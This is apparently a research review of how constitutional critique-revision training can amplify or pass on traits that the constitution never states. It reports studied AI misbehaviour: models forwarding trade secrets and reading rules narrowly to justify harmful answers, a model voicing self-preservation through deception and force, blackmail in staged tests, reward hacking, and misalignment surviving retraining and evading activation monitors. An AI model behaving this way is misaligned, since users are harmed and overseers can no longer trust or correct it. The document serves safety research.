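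In one published example, the assigned-rules model had a goal of serving Chinese interests, and an outsider asked it for trade secrets. It reasoned that the request was in line with the developer's instruction and forwarded the file, while the original model refused. Loyalty to America can't explain why it forwarded the file. The model's constitution tells it that a rule applies even when its point is unclear, so the training may have taught it to defer to written instructions in general, which none of the rules asks for. One example can't establish this, but a developer could test it by giving the model harmless instructions that it has good reason to ignore.

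The second row of the table should be read with more caution. The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, 25 times each, and a Claude judge flagged answers as subtly misaligned. It flagged 81 of the value-grounded model's answers, and 74 of those were politically sensitive. The researchers think the judge was too strict with a model that had learned to speak up for America, as its constitution required. But only 36 of the bare-rules model's 65 flagged answers were political. The other 29 are 14.5 per cent of all its answers, well above the original model's 1 per cent, and patriotism doesn't explain them as easily. None of the models, including the original, showed gross emergent misalignment.

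By contrast, on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models state things they believe to be false, all three versions lied less after reading the documents and training on their own answers. After reinforcement learning, they lied almost as often as they had originally. The self-written stage didn't make the models less honest, but honesty was one of the five rules, so the result mainly shows how hard it is to make the effect of a stated principle last.

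These results come from one LoRA training run per constitution on a single model, so a difference of a few points between versions could be chance. The experiment also had no control in which gpt-oss-20b trained only on its own answers, so it can't show whether the self-written stage increased harmful actions.

Khursheed and colleagues also found a disposition that emerged only when later training contradicted the constitution. They rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. By the end, the character-trained models reasoned before 92 per cent of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade is a small weapon. The figure for the original model after the same training was 34 per cent. After learning rules and being rewarded for breaking them, the character-trained models came to interpret the rules narrowly,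 though nobody had asked them to.

### Goblins and reassuring phrases

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is the best-documented case of a quirk that spread beyond the personality that encouraged it. According to OpenAI, responses from the optional Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses.

In the published part of the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI asks the model to be playful, to celebrate the strangeness of the world and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language," but doesn't mention goblins. OpenAI traced the model's habit of mentioning them to the personality's reward by comparing answers to the same task with and without creature words. The company meant to reward playfulness, and goblins happened to go with it, which fits Young's account of how unmentioned traits grow.

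How the habit spread is harder to establish. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit also grew in other answers. This shows that reinforcement learning can change behaviour outside the setting where the reward applies, even before anyone reuses the model's output. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it also found other favourite creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

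That data may have strengthened the habit, but by an unknown amount. GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected the model directly as well as through the reused text. The fix doesn't separate these two effects either, because the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data together.

The case also shows how a developer might miss an unlisted trait. Benchmark scores did not fall, and one goblin in an answer looks harmless. The company investigated because users and employees complained. A simple word list was also an imperfect filter, since most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

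Reassuring boilerplate arose in a similar way when Bai and colleagues overtrained models against a learned reward. In a published example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model firmly rejects the idea, then tells the user that they are worthy exactly as they are and that it is there to listen. Under one of the principles, the preferred response was the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give. Reassurance is a plausible sign of friendliness, so a preference model could easily learn to reward it everywhere.

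The fixes that helped all made the reward less extreme or more varied. Bai and colleagues drew from 16 principles instead of one and used the feedback model's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the trained model gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to 40 to 60 per cent produced better behaviour. Bai and colleagues judged these changes by reading samples, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

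Both cases show how a broad instruction can favour a narrow habit. A learned reward drove both habits, though, so neither case shows that a phrase would become more common under critique-revision training alone.

### Claude's "spiritual bliss"

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, their conversations tended to drift towards consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

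The system card doesn't identify a cause. One candidate is the pretraining data, which contains plenty of mystical writing and many stories about machines that become conscious. Another is character training, which Anthropic does with a variant of Constitutional AI. Maiya and colleagues quote the company's aim of encouraging "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness." Models with those traits might well turn to philosophy when they have nothing else to discuss, but this is a guess, and outsiders can't test it without the checkpoints from before and after character training.

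This drift differs from amplification through training because the weights don't change during a conversation. Each copy responds to the last message, so a slight leaning towards warmth or wonder can build up over dozens of turns through the text alone. The pattern shows that a small disposition can grow large when a model's output is repeatedly fed back as input, but not that fine-tuning would have the same effect.

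The drift could reach the weights if a developer trained on such conversations, and open character training does something close to this. Maiya and colleagues generated the student's conversations with itself by loosely following bliss-attractors, a public program by Tomek Korbak. In half of the conversations, the instructions gave the two copies "complete freedom". The researchers stopped at ten turns because longer conversations were more likely to become too esoteric to understand. They didn't measure whether the trained models became more mystical, but their list of traits includes "mystical" and "contemplative". Comparing the scores for those traits before and after the self-written stage would be an easy first test of whether this kind of drift carries over into training.

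### When unlisted traits improve

A principle can also improve behaviour that it doesn't mention. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, began with a problem in models trained only to be helpful. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, one such model suggested secrecy, force and deception. The same kind of model wrote the critiques and revisions in the original Constitutional AI recipe, so its statements about survival and power are good examples of dispositions that principles about harmlessness might not change.

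Kundu and colleagues wrote principles against five specific traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. They trained a preference model on choices that a pretrained model made under these principles. They then trained another with a constitution that asked only for what is best for humanity. The tests covered nine traits, and each question had one risky answer and one harmless one.

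When the researchers used the broad principle as the reward for reinforcement learning, the resulting assistant was nearly as harmless as one trained with the usual list of specific harms. It also expressed much less desire for power, so the broad principle had reduced a trait that the narrower list left in place, although neither constitution named it.

The evidence is limited for critique-revision training because the broad principle guided choices between answers, not rewrites. Only the largest models, with up to 175 billion parameters, generalised well. The tests also measured models' stated preferences, which might differ from their behaviour. Specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

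*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on law and AI, discusses a warning from Kundu and colleagues that a model left to interpret a phrase like "good for humanity" may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to see before release. The same generalisation that suppresses a desire for power could also spread a political slant.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that unwanted dispositions can also survive training that doesn't cover them. In a shorter account of their research, Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of conversations, with no examples of the model using tools. When they ran a smaller version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of harmful actions in staged scenarios fell only slightly and levelled off early. The training left the disposition mostly in place and did not amplify it.

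According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an unofficial summary, training on answers that explained their ethical reasoning cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 22 to 3 per cent, while the same answers without the reasoning cut it only to 15 per cent. The summary also reports that three million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test scenarios. These figures are secondhand, but they fit the earlier result from Kutasov and colleagues, in which rewriting the advice under the constitution greatly changed behaviour in situations that the advice never depicted.

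When Khursheed and colleagues compared their three constitutions, however, giving a reason for the rules made little difference to misalignment, honesty or resistance to later training. The value-grounded model had the smallest rise in harmful actions, but the researchers don't read much into this because they had only one run per version. The reasons they tested were also unusual. Loyalty to one country is a strange basis for honesty, and "because the constitution says so" explains very little. The result therefore casts doubt on the claim that explanations always help, but it is weaker evidence against the work on Claude.

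One of their controls does support generalisation beyond the written rules. Halfway through the training that rewarded harmful answers to disguised requests, the character-trained models gave such answers 60 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent for the original model. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm did about as well as the other character-trained models, so something else in the character training slowed the learning, such as the rule about honesty or the general practice of reasoning from a constitution. By the end of training, though, the character-trained models answered harmfully about as often as the original.

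Broad principles probably affect some unlisted traits much more than others. A principle about the good of humanity can affect a model's desire for power, because the model can connect the two, but it gives a critic no reason to object to a fondness for goblins or haiku about snow. The most useful traits to track in an experiment on amplification may therefore be those that seem morally insignificant, because the constitution is least likely to push them either way.

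## Does a misaligned model pass on its misalignment while correcting itself?

Failing to cover a fondness for goblins in a constitution is fairly harmless. A model that is broadly misaligned without its developer knowing is more worrying. Suppose the model answers most questions sensibly but sometimes deceives users or gives dangerous advice. The developer has it criticise and revise its answers under a constitution about harmlessness, then trains the same model on the revisions.

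Training on the revised answers could have two opposing effects. The answers are harmless, and training on harmless answers usually makes a model behave better. But a misaligned model wrote them, and training on a model's text can pass on traits that a reader can't see in it, especially when the two models share an initialization.

No published study seems to have run critique-revision training on a model known to be misaligned. In the closest studies, researchers misalign a model on purpose, then measure how much of the misalignment passes to another model or how hard it is to undo.

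### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which the assistant answered every programming request with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for, without warning them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and in their tests neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the assistant's behaviour without implying that the assistant means harm.

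Other researchers have since found emergent misalignment in smaller open models and with other data, including bad medical and financial advice. Because models wrote most of these datasets, subliminal learning might have caused some of the misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues therefore trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment than the most up-voted ones, though both caused some. Across their datasets, misalignment generally grew as the training loss fell and varied widely from one test question to another. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in all four models tested, including those least misaligned beforehand.

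Training data can cause misalignment without being harmful. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), models became broadly misaligned after training on false but innocuous answers about subjects such as cooking and sports, and the effect was stronger the more firmly a model disbelieved the answers. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, but the models carried the behaviour into contexts where it was inappropriate. The share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29–51 per cent, depending on the model.

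Harmless-looking revisions are therefore weak evidence that training on them is safe. For instance, a constitution that led a model to write things it believed to be false might make the model less aligned, although nobody has tested this with revisions.

### A misaligned teacher and an aligned student

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how much misalignment passes from one model to another through answers that look harmless. They built 12 datasets, one for each combination of three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). Each prompt has a good and a bad answer. In one, a user who feels well wonders whether to stop taking an antidepressant. The good answer is that the user should consult the prescribing doctor, and the bad one is that they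 can simply stop.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on the bad answers from one dataset to make a teacher, and used the original, aligned model as the student. The teacher answered 240 everyday prompts on 29 topics, five times each, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The student learned only from answers that scored at least 60 on both.

Askin and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on these answers with off-policy and on-policy distillation. In their on-policy version, the teacher supplied only the probabilities of the tokens the student chose. The table gives the share of test answers that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over all teachers and all 12 kinds of test prompt.

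| Model | Misaligned teacher | Student, supervised | Student, off-policy | Student, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

Every student's average was lower than its teacher's, so misalignment was transmitted but not amplified. Supervised fine-tuning, the method closest to critique-revision training, transmitted the least, but its students still reached more than half of their teachers' rate after training on filtered answers.

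Some of the misalignment that passed to the student was probably visible in the teacher's answers. An answer can score 60 out of 100 and still be a little reckless, and some of the prompts invite slanted advice, such as one from a user who has had enough of her husband. A second experiment with Llama used mathematics problems, which leave much less room for bad advice. On a narrower set of medical and sports prompts, the student trained on the teacher's everyday answers was misaligned 57.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25.6 per cent for the one trained on the teacher's mathematics answers and 6.7 per cent for the original model. A hidden signal therefore seems to account for some of the transfer, but the content of the prompts matters a great deal.

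Filtering also failed in the on-policy runs. The researchers removed the student's own misaligned answers before each update, which left 80 to 85 per cent of the samples, but the student became as misaligned as it did without the filter. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher shifts the student's behaviour broadly, rather than only reinforcing occasional bad answers.

### Who supplies the probabilities

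In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes the data, so its influence is hard to separate from the data's content. Distillation can separate the two by having one model write the text and another supply the target probabilities.

Askin and colleagues used two misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained on bad medical tutoring and the other on bad sports summaries. Students of the tutoring teacher gave misaligned test answers 52.8 per cent of the time when that teacher had also written the text, and 51.7 per cent when the summarising model had. For students of the summarising teacher, the rates were 16.4 per cent with its own text and 12.8 per cent with the tutoring model's. As in the teachers, the students' misalignment spread easily between domains but less easily between tasks.

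An aligned teacher could even realign a misaligned student using harmful text. The researchers distilled misaligned models on 800 of the bad answers that had misaligned them, with the original aligned model supplying the probabilities. Llama's misalignment rate fell from 75.3 to 3.3 per cent and Qwen's from 70.1 to 0.4 per cent. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which way a student changes and where, while the data determine how much.

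Revising a misaligned model's answers doesn't remove the misalignment from its token probabilities. A student trained to match those probabilities could learn from the words the model might have written as well as from its revisions. A developer distilling revised answers could easily overlook this. Critique-revision training normally uses only the sampled text, which limits the risk.

### How easily can training undo the damage?

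In these experiments, fine-tuning realigned models much more effectively than it misaligned them. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned each misaligned model on the good answers from one of the 12 datasets. For most combinations, misalignment on the 240 everyday prompts fell to nearly zero, even when the good answers came from a different domain and task than the bad ones. For example, good sports summaries could realign a model that had learned to give bad medical advice.

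Off-policy distillation on an aligned teacher's answers to everyday prompts also worked, cutting Llama's rate from 75.3 to 0.4 per cent and Qwen's from 70.1 to 0.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training makes them easier to realign than to misalign.

This is encouraging for critique-revision training, because it suggests that a constitution doesn't need to cover the domain in which a model went wrong. But the repair always drew on a source that was not misaligned. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an unrelated model from Google, wrote the good answers, and the aligned teacher was the original model before it became misaligned. A misaligned model that revises its own answers has neither of these sources. The experiments also covered only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, trained with LoRA adapters. Another model judged the answers, though it agreed with a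 human on 88 to 96 per cent of a sample.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

A repaired model can still misbehave in situations that resemble the original bad data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. They tested it on the eight open-ended questions from the emergent misalignment research, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" After 10,000 conversations, about 0.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. With a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 0.41 per cent, and most of the misaligned answers came from two questions.

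This is a weak form of persistence. In the original research, coding cues raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20 to 65 per cent, so the correction removed nearly all of the problem. A developer would find what remained only by testing with the right cue.

The trace was much larger when the researchers mixed bad and good data in one training run. GPT-4o trained on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 25 per cent of the time with the coding prompt. With only 20 per cent insecure code, the rate with the coding prompt was still 22.3 per cent. This suggests that in critique-revision training, a critic that misses some harmful answers could leave a model that looks safe in general but misbehaves on the kinds of prompt where the critic failed.

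Misalignment persisted more strongly in a setting closer to commercial practice. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned *reward hacking*, or earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training with human feedback then removed the resulting misalignment in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70 per cent of the original effect remained on some measures when the model carried out tasks on its own. A harmlessness constitution applied only to chat prompts could leave the same gap.

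MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried removing the reward-hacking episodes from the data. Askin and colleagues report that the misalignment persisted downstream, and cite this as an example of subliminal learning. Askin and colleagues give no rates, so it is unclear how much the filter helped. If the finding is right, filtering out every example of the bad behaviour can still leave the broader disposition that went with it.

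Filters may work better when they target the visible behaviour itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a test environment where reward hacking always involves tampering with a file, so comparing versions of the file can detect it. About 1.2 per cent of the training examples written by a leading commercial model contained such hacks, although nobody had asked for them. The study recommends filtering out such examples before training wherever an exact check exists. No such check exists for broad misalignment, and a constitution about harmlessness doesn't provide one.

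Some evidence of remaining misalignment also comes from models' internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that strongly affects whether a model gives misaligned answers. After a model misaligned by training on insecure code was further trained on correct health advice, this feature was less active, but still more active than before the misalignment. Measuring the feature could reveal lasting misalignment that a questionnaire misses, though higher activity doesn't show that the model would ever behave in a misaligned way.

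### Response length and repeated cycles

In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues challenged the evidence on both misalignment and realignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice barely affected it, so the realignment looked quick and lasting.

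The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to similar lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again. According to the abstract, the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but the paper gives no figures for this, and one caption describes realignment soon after the change. The result comes mainly from one model and one dataset. Rao and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have overstated how robust emergent misalignment is, but they don't deny that it exists.

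Answer length is a particular concern in critique-revision training because revised answers often differ in length from first drafts. A model might learn to behave well when it writes long, careful answers but keep its old habits in short ones. A developer who tested it only on prompts that call for long answers would then overestimate how much the training had corrected it.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) also suggests that realignment is not always easy. The researchers misaligned and realigned Llama 3.1 over five rounds. In the first round, realigning it with one widely used set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness lowered its unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63. In later rounds, the score stayed near 0.77 whichever kind of training came last. Even when the researchers used the same dataset for both kinds of training, swapping the preferred and rejected answers,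 the second did not exactly undo the first.

### When the same weights write and learn

In the transfer experiments by Askin and colleagues, the teacher's weights differ from the student's, so training can move the student towards the teacher. The original Constitutional AI recipe has the same structure if the RLHF model that writes the revisions is misaligned and the pretrained learner is not. The supervised results suggest that the learner would then pick up some of the misalignment, though it might be less than in those experiments, because revision under a constitution could remove slanted advice that scored above 60.

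A model that trains on its own revisions has no separate teacher to move towards, so only the critique context and any filtering or uneven sampling can push its misalignment in a consistent direction.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. A system prompt told the model to give obviously wrong answers, and the researchers kept that prompt during training. They expected pure self-distillation to produce almost no change, so they discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a". When the prompt was present, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on answers by Qwen3-32B.

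DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved when trained on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not. In further tests, misalignment was higher when the training text was less probable under the learner model. If less probable corrections also have a larger effect, a model's own revisions would help less than Gemini's answers did in Askin and colleagues' study, because the model assigns its own revisions a higher probability.

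Whether the misalignment shrinks then depends on how the model behaves when it can see the constitution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misaligned persona writes 20 per cent of a model's revisions and a well-behaved persona writes the rest. A checker discards revisions that are still harmful. If 99 per cent of the well-behaved persona's revisions pass but only 50 per cent of the misaligned persona's do, the misaligned persona's share of the remaining data falls to about 11 per cent. If the misaligned persona behaves well whenever it sees the constitution, so that 99 per cent of its revisions pass too, its share stays at 20 per cent.

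In the second case, the model would learn to give harmless answers to the training prompts but could remain misaligned everywhere else. The misaligned persona's share would grow only if its revisions passed the checker more often than the well-behaved persona's. That could happen if the checker favoured a trait such as confidence, which bad advice often has.

It also matters whether a misaligned critic can detect its own faults. The models that Chacón Menke and Phan stripped of their refusals often overlooked harm in their answers. But Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Vaugrante and colleagues in which emergently misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and lowered the rating after realignment. A model might recognise its misalignment when asked directly and still not mention it in a critique of a recipe or an essay.

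Research on repeated training doesn't answer the question either. The misalignment that Roe and colleagues planted rarely grew, Abdel Sadek and colleagues started with safe models, and Africa and Mani used no critiques.

Two other methods come closer to a direct test, but their results conflict. In *recontextualization*, which Dubiński and colleagues attribute to Azarbal and colleagues, a model writes answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them under instructions that permit it. The trained model resists misbehaviour even when the instructions allow it. Critique-revision training also teaches a model to behave without certain instructions as it did with them, so this result suggests that self-correction can work.

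By contrast, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with GPT-4.1, training on self-reports from emergently misaligned models passed on broad misalignment at least as strongly as training on the original bad data did. Text written by a misaligned model can therefore pass on its misalignment. But a self-report describes the model, so it may openly state the misalignment that a revision is supposed to remove.

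## What experiment would show that critique-revision training amplifies an unstated trait?

To show amplification, researchers would have to train a model on its own revised answers and find that an unstated trait had become stronger on ordinary prompts that don't include the constitution. They would also have to show that the critiques and revisions caused the increase. No published study seems to do both. Roe and colleagues left out the critiques, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced them with a fixed cue and trained on token probabilities. The full test needs only open models and existing methods.

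### Fixing the list of traits before training

The cleanest design uses the same checkpoint to write the critiques and revisions and to train on them, so a difference in weights between writer and learner can't affect the result. An open model with seven or eight billion parameters would be large enough, as long as its developer has also released the pretrained version, which helps to identify lost safety training later.

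Before training, the researchers give this checkpoint several thousand ordinary prompts and look for habits that distinguish its answers from those of unrelated models. The list of habits should be long, and could include stock phrases, favourite subjects for poems, political leanings, flattery, refusals and lying in staged scenarios. In subliminal learning, Zhao and Zhong usually found that some trait other than the teacher's had gained the most, so an experiment that tracked a single trait could easily miss the one that grew.

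Next, several people, and models from different developers, read the constitution, the templates and the worked examples, and strike out every trait that these imply. The templates matter because they can call for caution or brevity when the constitution doesn't, as those from Bell and colleagues do. Their critique template also makes the critic list the changes it requires, so searching those lists would show whether any critique called for a trait that the constitution never mentions.

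If the researchers choose traits by taking the most frequent of several hundred candidate phrases in a first sample, those phrases will rank high partly by luck and will seem to become less common when measured again. This could hide real growth, so the researchers should choose the phrases from one sample and measure their starting rates on a fresh one.

The experimenters should then publish the list, the test prompts, the number of rounds, the smallest increase that will count and the checkpoint they will test. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint afterwards would bias the experiment towards finding growth.

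### The comparison arms

In the main arm, the checkpoint answers prompts, critiques and revises its answers under the constitution, and trains on the revisions. The researchers sample at temperature 1 without truncation, give every request its own random seed, and make one pass through the data, because other settings can make a phrase more common even without critique. The other arms use the same prompts and settings, and their answers are of similar length.

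Training the checkpoint on its own unrevised answers shows the effect of self-training without critique. If the trait grows as much as in the main arm, the cause is probably the sampling or the choice of prompts.

One arm keeps the critique and revision steps but uses a principle unrelated to the trait, such as writing dates in a particular format. This isolates the effect of rewriting itself, including any drift back to values from earlier training, as Bell and colleagues saw with Self-Refine. If the trait grows equally under the constitution and the date rule, the growth comes from revising itself.

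In another arm, an unrelated model criticises and revises the checkpoint's first answers under the real constitution. If the trait still grows when the checkpoint trains on these revisions, the constitution probably favours it. The researchers have to confirm that the unrelated model rarely shows the trait, because many assistants share habits such as flattery.

To test for a hidden signal, the researchers also need a reviser with the same pretrained ancestor as the checkpoint. They use a system prompt to give this related model and the unrelated one the same harmless preference, such as a liking for otters, and delete every revision that mentions otters. If the checkpoint comes to prefer otters after training on the related model's revisions but not the unrelated model's, then revisions can pass on a trait that a reader can't see in them.

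A further arm has another model paraphrase the main arm's revisions, which changes the wording but keeps the content and most of the attitude. The paraphraser must not have the trait or share ancestry with the model being trained, because a paraphraser can pass on its own traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) had a teacher that loved a particular animal paraphrase text without changing its meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. Blank and colleagues reproduced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B with a preference for tigers.

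The researchers can also train an unrelated learner on the main arm's revisions, since it should pick up a visible trait more readily than a hidden one.

Finally, the experimenters run the main arm and the unrevised arm for five rounds, once restarting from the original weights each round and once continuing from the previous round's weights. If the trait grew only under continued training, that would mean small changes accumulate in the weights. If it grew under both, that would mean the text alone can pass the trait from one round to the next.

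The experiment also needs a case where the answer is known. In one extra arm, a hidden instruction makes the reviser add a chosen phrase to a few more revisions than usual. If the tests can't detect an increase in how often that phrase appears, they couldn't have detected a similar effect from the critiques.

### Rival explanations

Suppose a trait has grown in the main arm. The table shows whether each explanation predicts that it will also grow in the other arms. "No" means that the explanation gives no reason to expect growth.

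| Arm or sign | Principles implied the trait | Trait visible in the text | Hidden signal under shared weights | Loss of earlier safety training | General degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own unrevised answers | No | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Own revisions, irrelevant principle | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated model's revisions | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main arm's revisions, paraphrased | Yes | Partly | Little | Yes | Yes |
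| Unrelated learner, main arm's revisions | Yes | Yes | Little | Perhaps | Yes |
| Otter preference passes from the relative only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Other signs | Readers can link the trait to a principle | Readers or filters find it in the revisions | Readers and filters find nothing | Refusals weaken but abilities hold | Abilities and coherence fall |

Growth through visible text or a hidden signal would count as amplification of an unstated trait. Growth in a trait that the principles imply would not, because that trait isn't unstated. Loss of safety training and general degradation would not count either, because in both cases training has removed something the model had. They may be just as harmful, but they need a different remedy.

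Several of these patterns could occur together. For example, a phrase might become more common partly because revisions contain more of it and partly because the model is becoming repetitive. The researchers should therefore check whether increases occur and compare their sizes.

Comparing the arms does little to distinguish lost safety training from degradation, so the researchers need other tests. If safety training is wearing away, the model's answers to harmful requests should move towards those of the pretrained version, while its mathematics and instruction-following hold up. Degradation should damage those abilities too. A judge can check separately for broken text. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instructed theirs to flag only mechanically unusable text, such as endless repetition, and to accept fluent text however offensive it was. Discarding broken checkpoints would hide how often they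 occur, so the researchers should report them.

Deciding whether a trait was visible in the text is also hard. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) offers a useful test, in which a model is given only a training dataset and must predict how fine-tuning on it would change another model, including on unrelated prompts. Each prediction must be specific enough to test and must point to a feature of the data. A trait was visible if such a judge reads the revisions before anyone tests the trained model and predicts the trait that later grows.

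The trait may still be in the data even if the judge misses it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, which recovers an approximation of the teacher's hidden prompt from the data. It worked even on datasets that barely changed the behaviour of Llama 3 students. Finding a signal in revisions would therefore not show that a model had learned the trait, so researchers would still have to test the model.

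### Measures and their weak points

Counting how often a behaviour occurs is the most direct measure, and anyone can check it. Longer answers give a phrase more room to appear, so the researchers should also report the count per thousand words. The count also depends on the prompts. The researchers should test under several system prompts, including the one from training, because a trait can be strong under one and absent under another.

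For a broader view, researchers could use the trait-choice test from Maiya and colleagues, in which a model picks one of two traits to adopt. The test has three wordings, which tell the model to pick the trait it would most like to adopt, the one it feels is most like itself, or one at random. Comparing results across the wordings would show how much the choice depends on the instruction.

Because the ratings from this test are relative, a constitution that makes a model choose "gentle" and "patient" more often will lower the ratings of traits it never affected. With about 350 trials per trait, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 percentage points or more in how often a model picks a trait, so it would miss the small increases that matter in a single round.

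Asking a model to describe itself is easy and could suggest traits for a follow-up experiment, but its answers shouldn't be used to decide whether a trait has grown. Maiya and colleagues cite studies that found only a weak correlation between assistants' self-reports and people's perceptions of them. Most tests of self-description also ask about behaviour that researchers trained into the model on purpose. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets the harder and more relevant task of explaining changes that the training did not target.

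Measuring flattery and deception usually requires a model as judge. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) warns that models from the same family share biases, so agreement between them is weak evidence. It cites work showing that model judges favour their own output and that panels from several families outperform a single judge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran this risk when they scored harmfulness on one benchmark with Qwen3 14B, a model from one of the two families they were testing. Judges from at least two unrelated developers should score answers from all the arms in random order, without knowing which arm each came from.

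Researchers can also look for a trait in a model's internal activity. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait with its activations when it was prompted to suppress it. The difference is a *persona vector*, a steering vector for the trait. To see whether training has moved a model towards the trait, researchers measure how far its activations have shifted along the vector.

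Later work suggests that this measure raises too many false alarms to be used alone. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues fine-tuned four open models and examined 468 checkpoints, 217 of which gave misaligned answers more than 6 per cent of the time. A monitor based on a persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7 per cent of those 217 but wrongly flagged 25.5 per cent of the others. A monitor that combined seven directions, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, missed 1.8 per cent and wrongly flagged 2 per cent.

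Harmless training moves activations too. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the safe answers moved the activations 72 per cent as far as the dangerous ones did, although misaligned answers stayed below 0.5 per cent in all four models. The seven-direction monitor could mostly tell the two kinds of training apart, but it was unreliable when the starting model was already misaligned, even after recalibration. That is a serious limitation here, because the starting model already has the trait.

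*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure cannot extract a vector for some traits, though a related fine-tuned model can sometimes supply one. It does not establish whether the results survive further fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied only four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) and notes that the method needs coherent text in which the trait is strong, so it might not work for a mild fondness for goblins. Activations are therefore best used to explain a change that researchers have already found in behaviour.

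### How many answers and training runs?

Suppose the starting model uses a phrase in 10 per cent of its answers and the trained model uses it in 13 per cent. To detect this difference 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the researchers need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers from each model, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. This gives 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,770 answers per model. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does the same calculation.

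| Comparison | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|
| 10% against 13% | 1,770 |
| 10% against 12% (the toy model's first round) | 3,840 |
| 10% against 13%, with a strict correction for 50 traits | 3,850 |
| 1% against 1.34% (the same shift in log-odds, for a rarer trait) | 15,700 |
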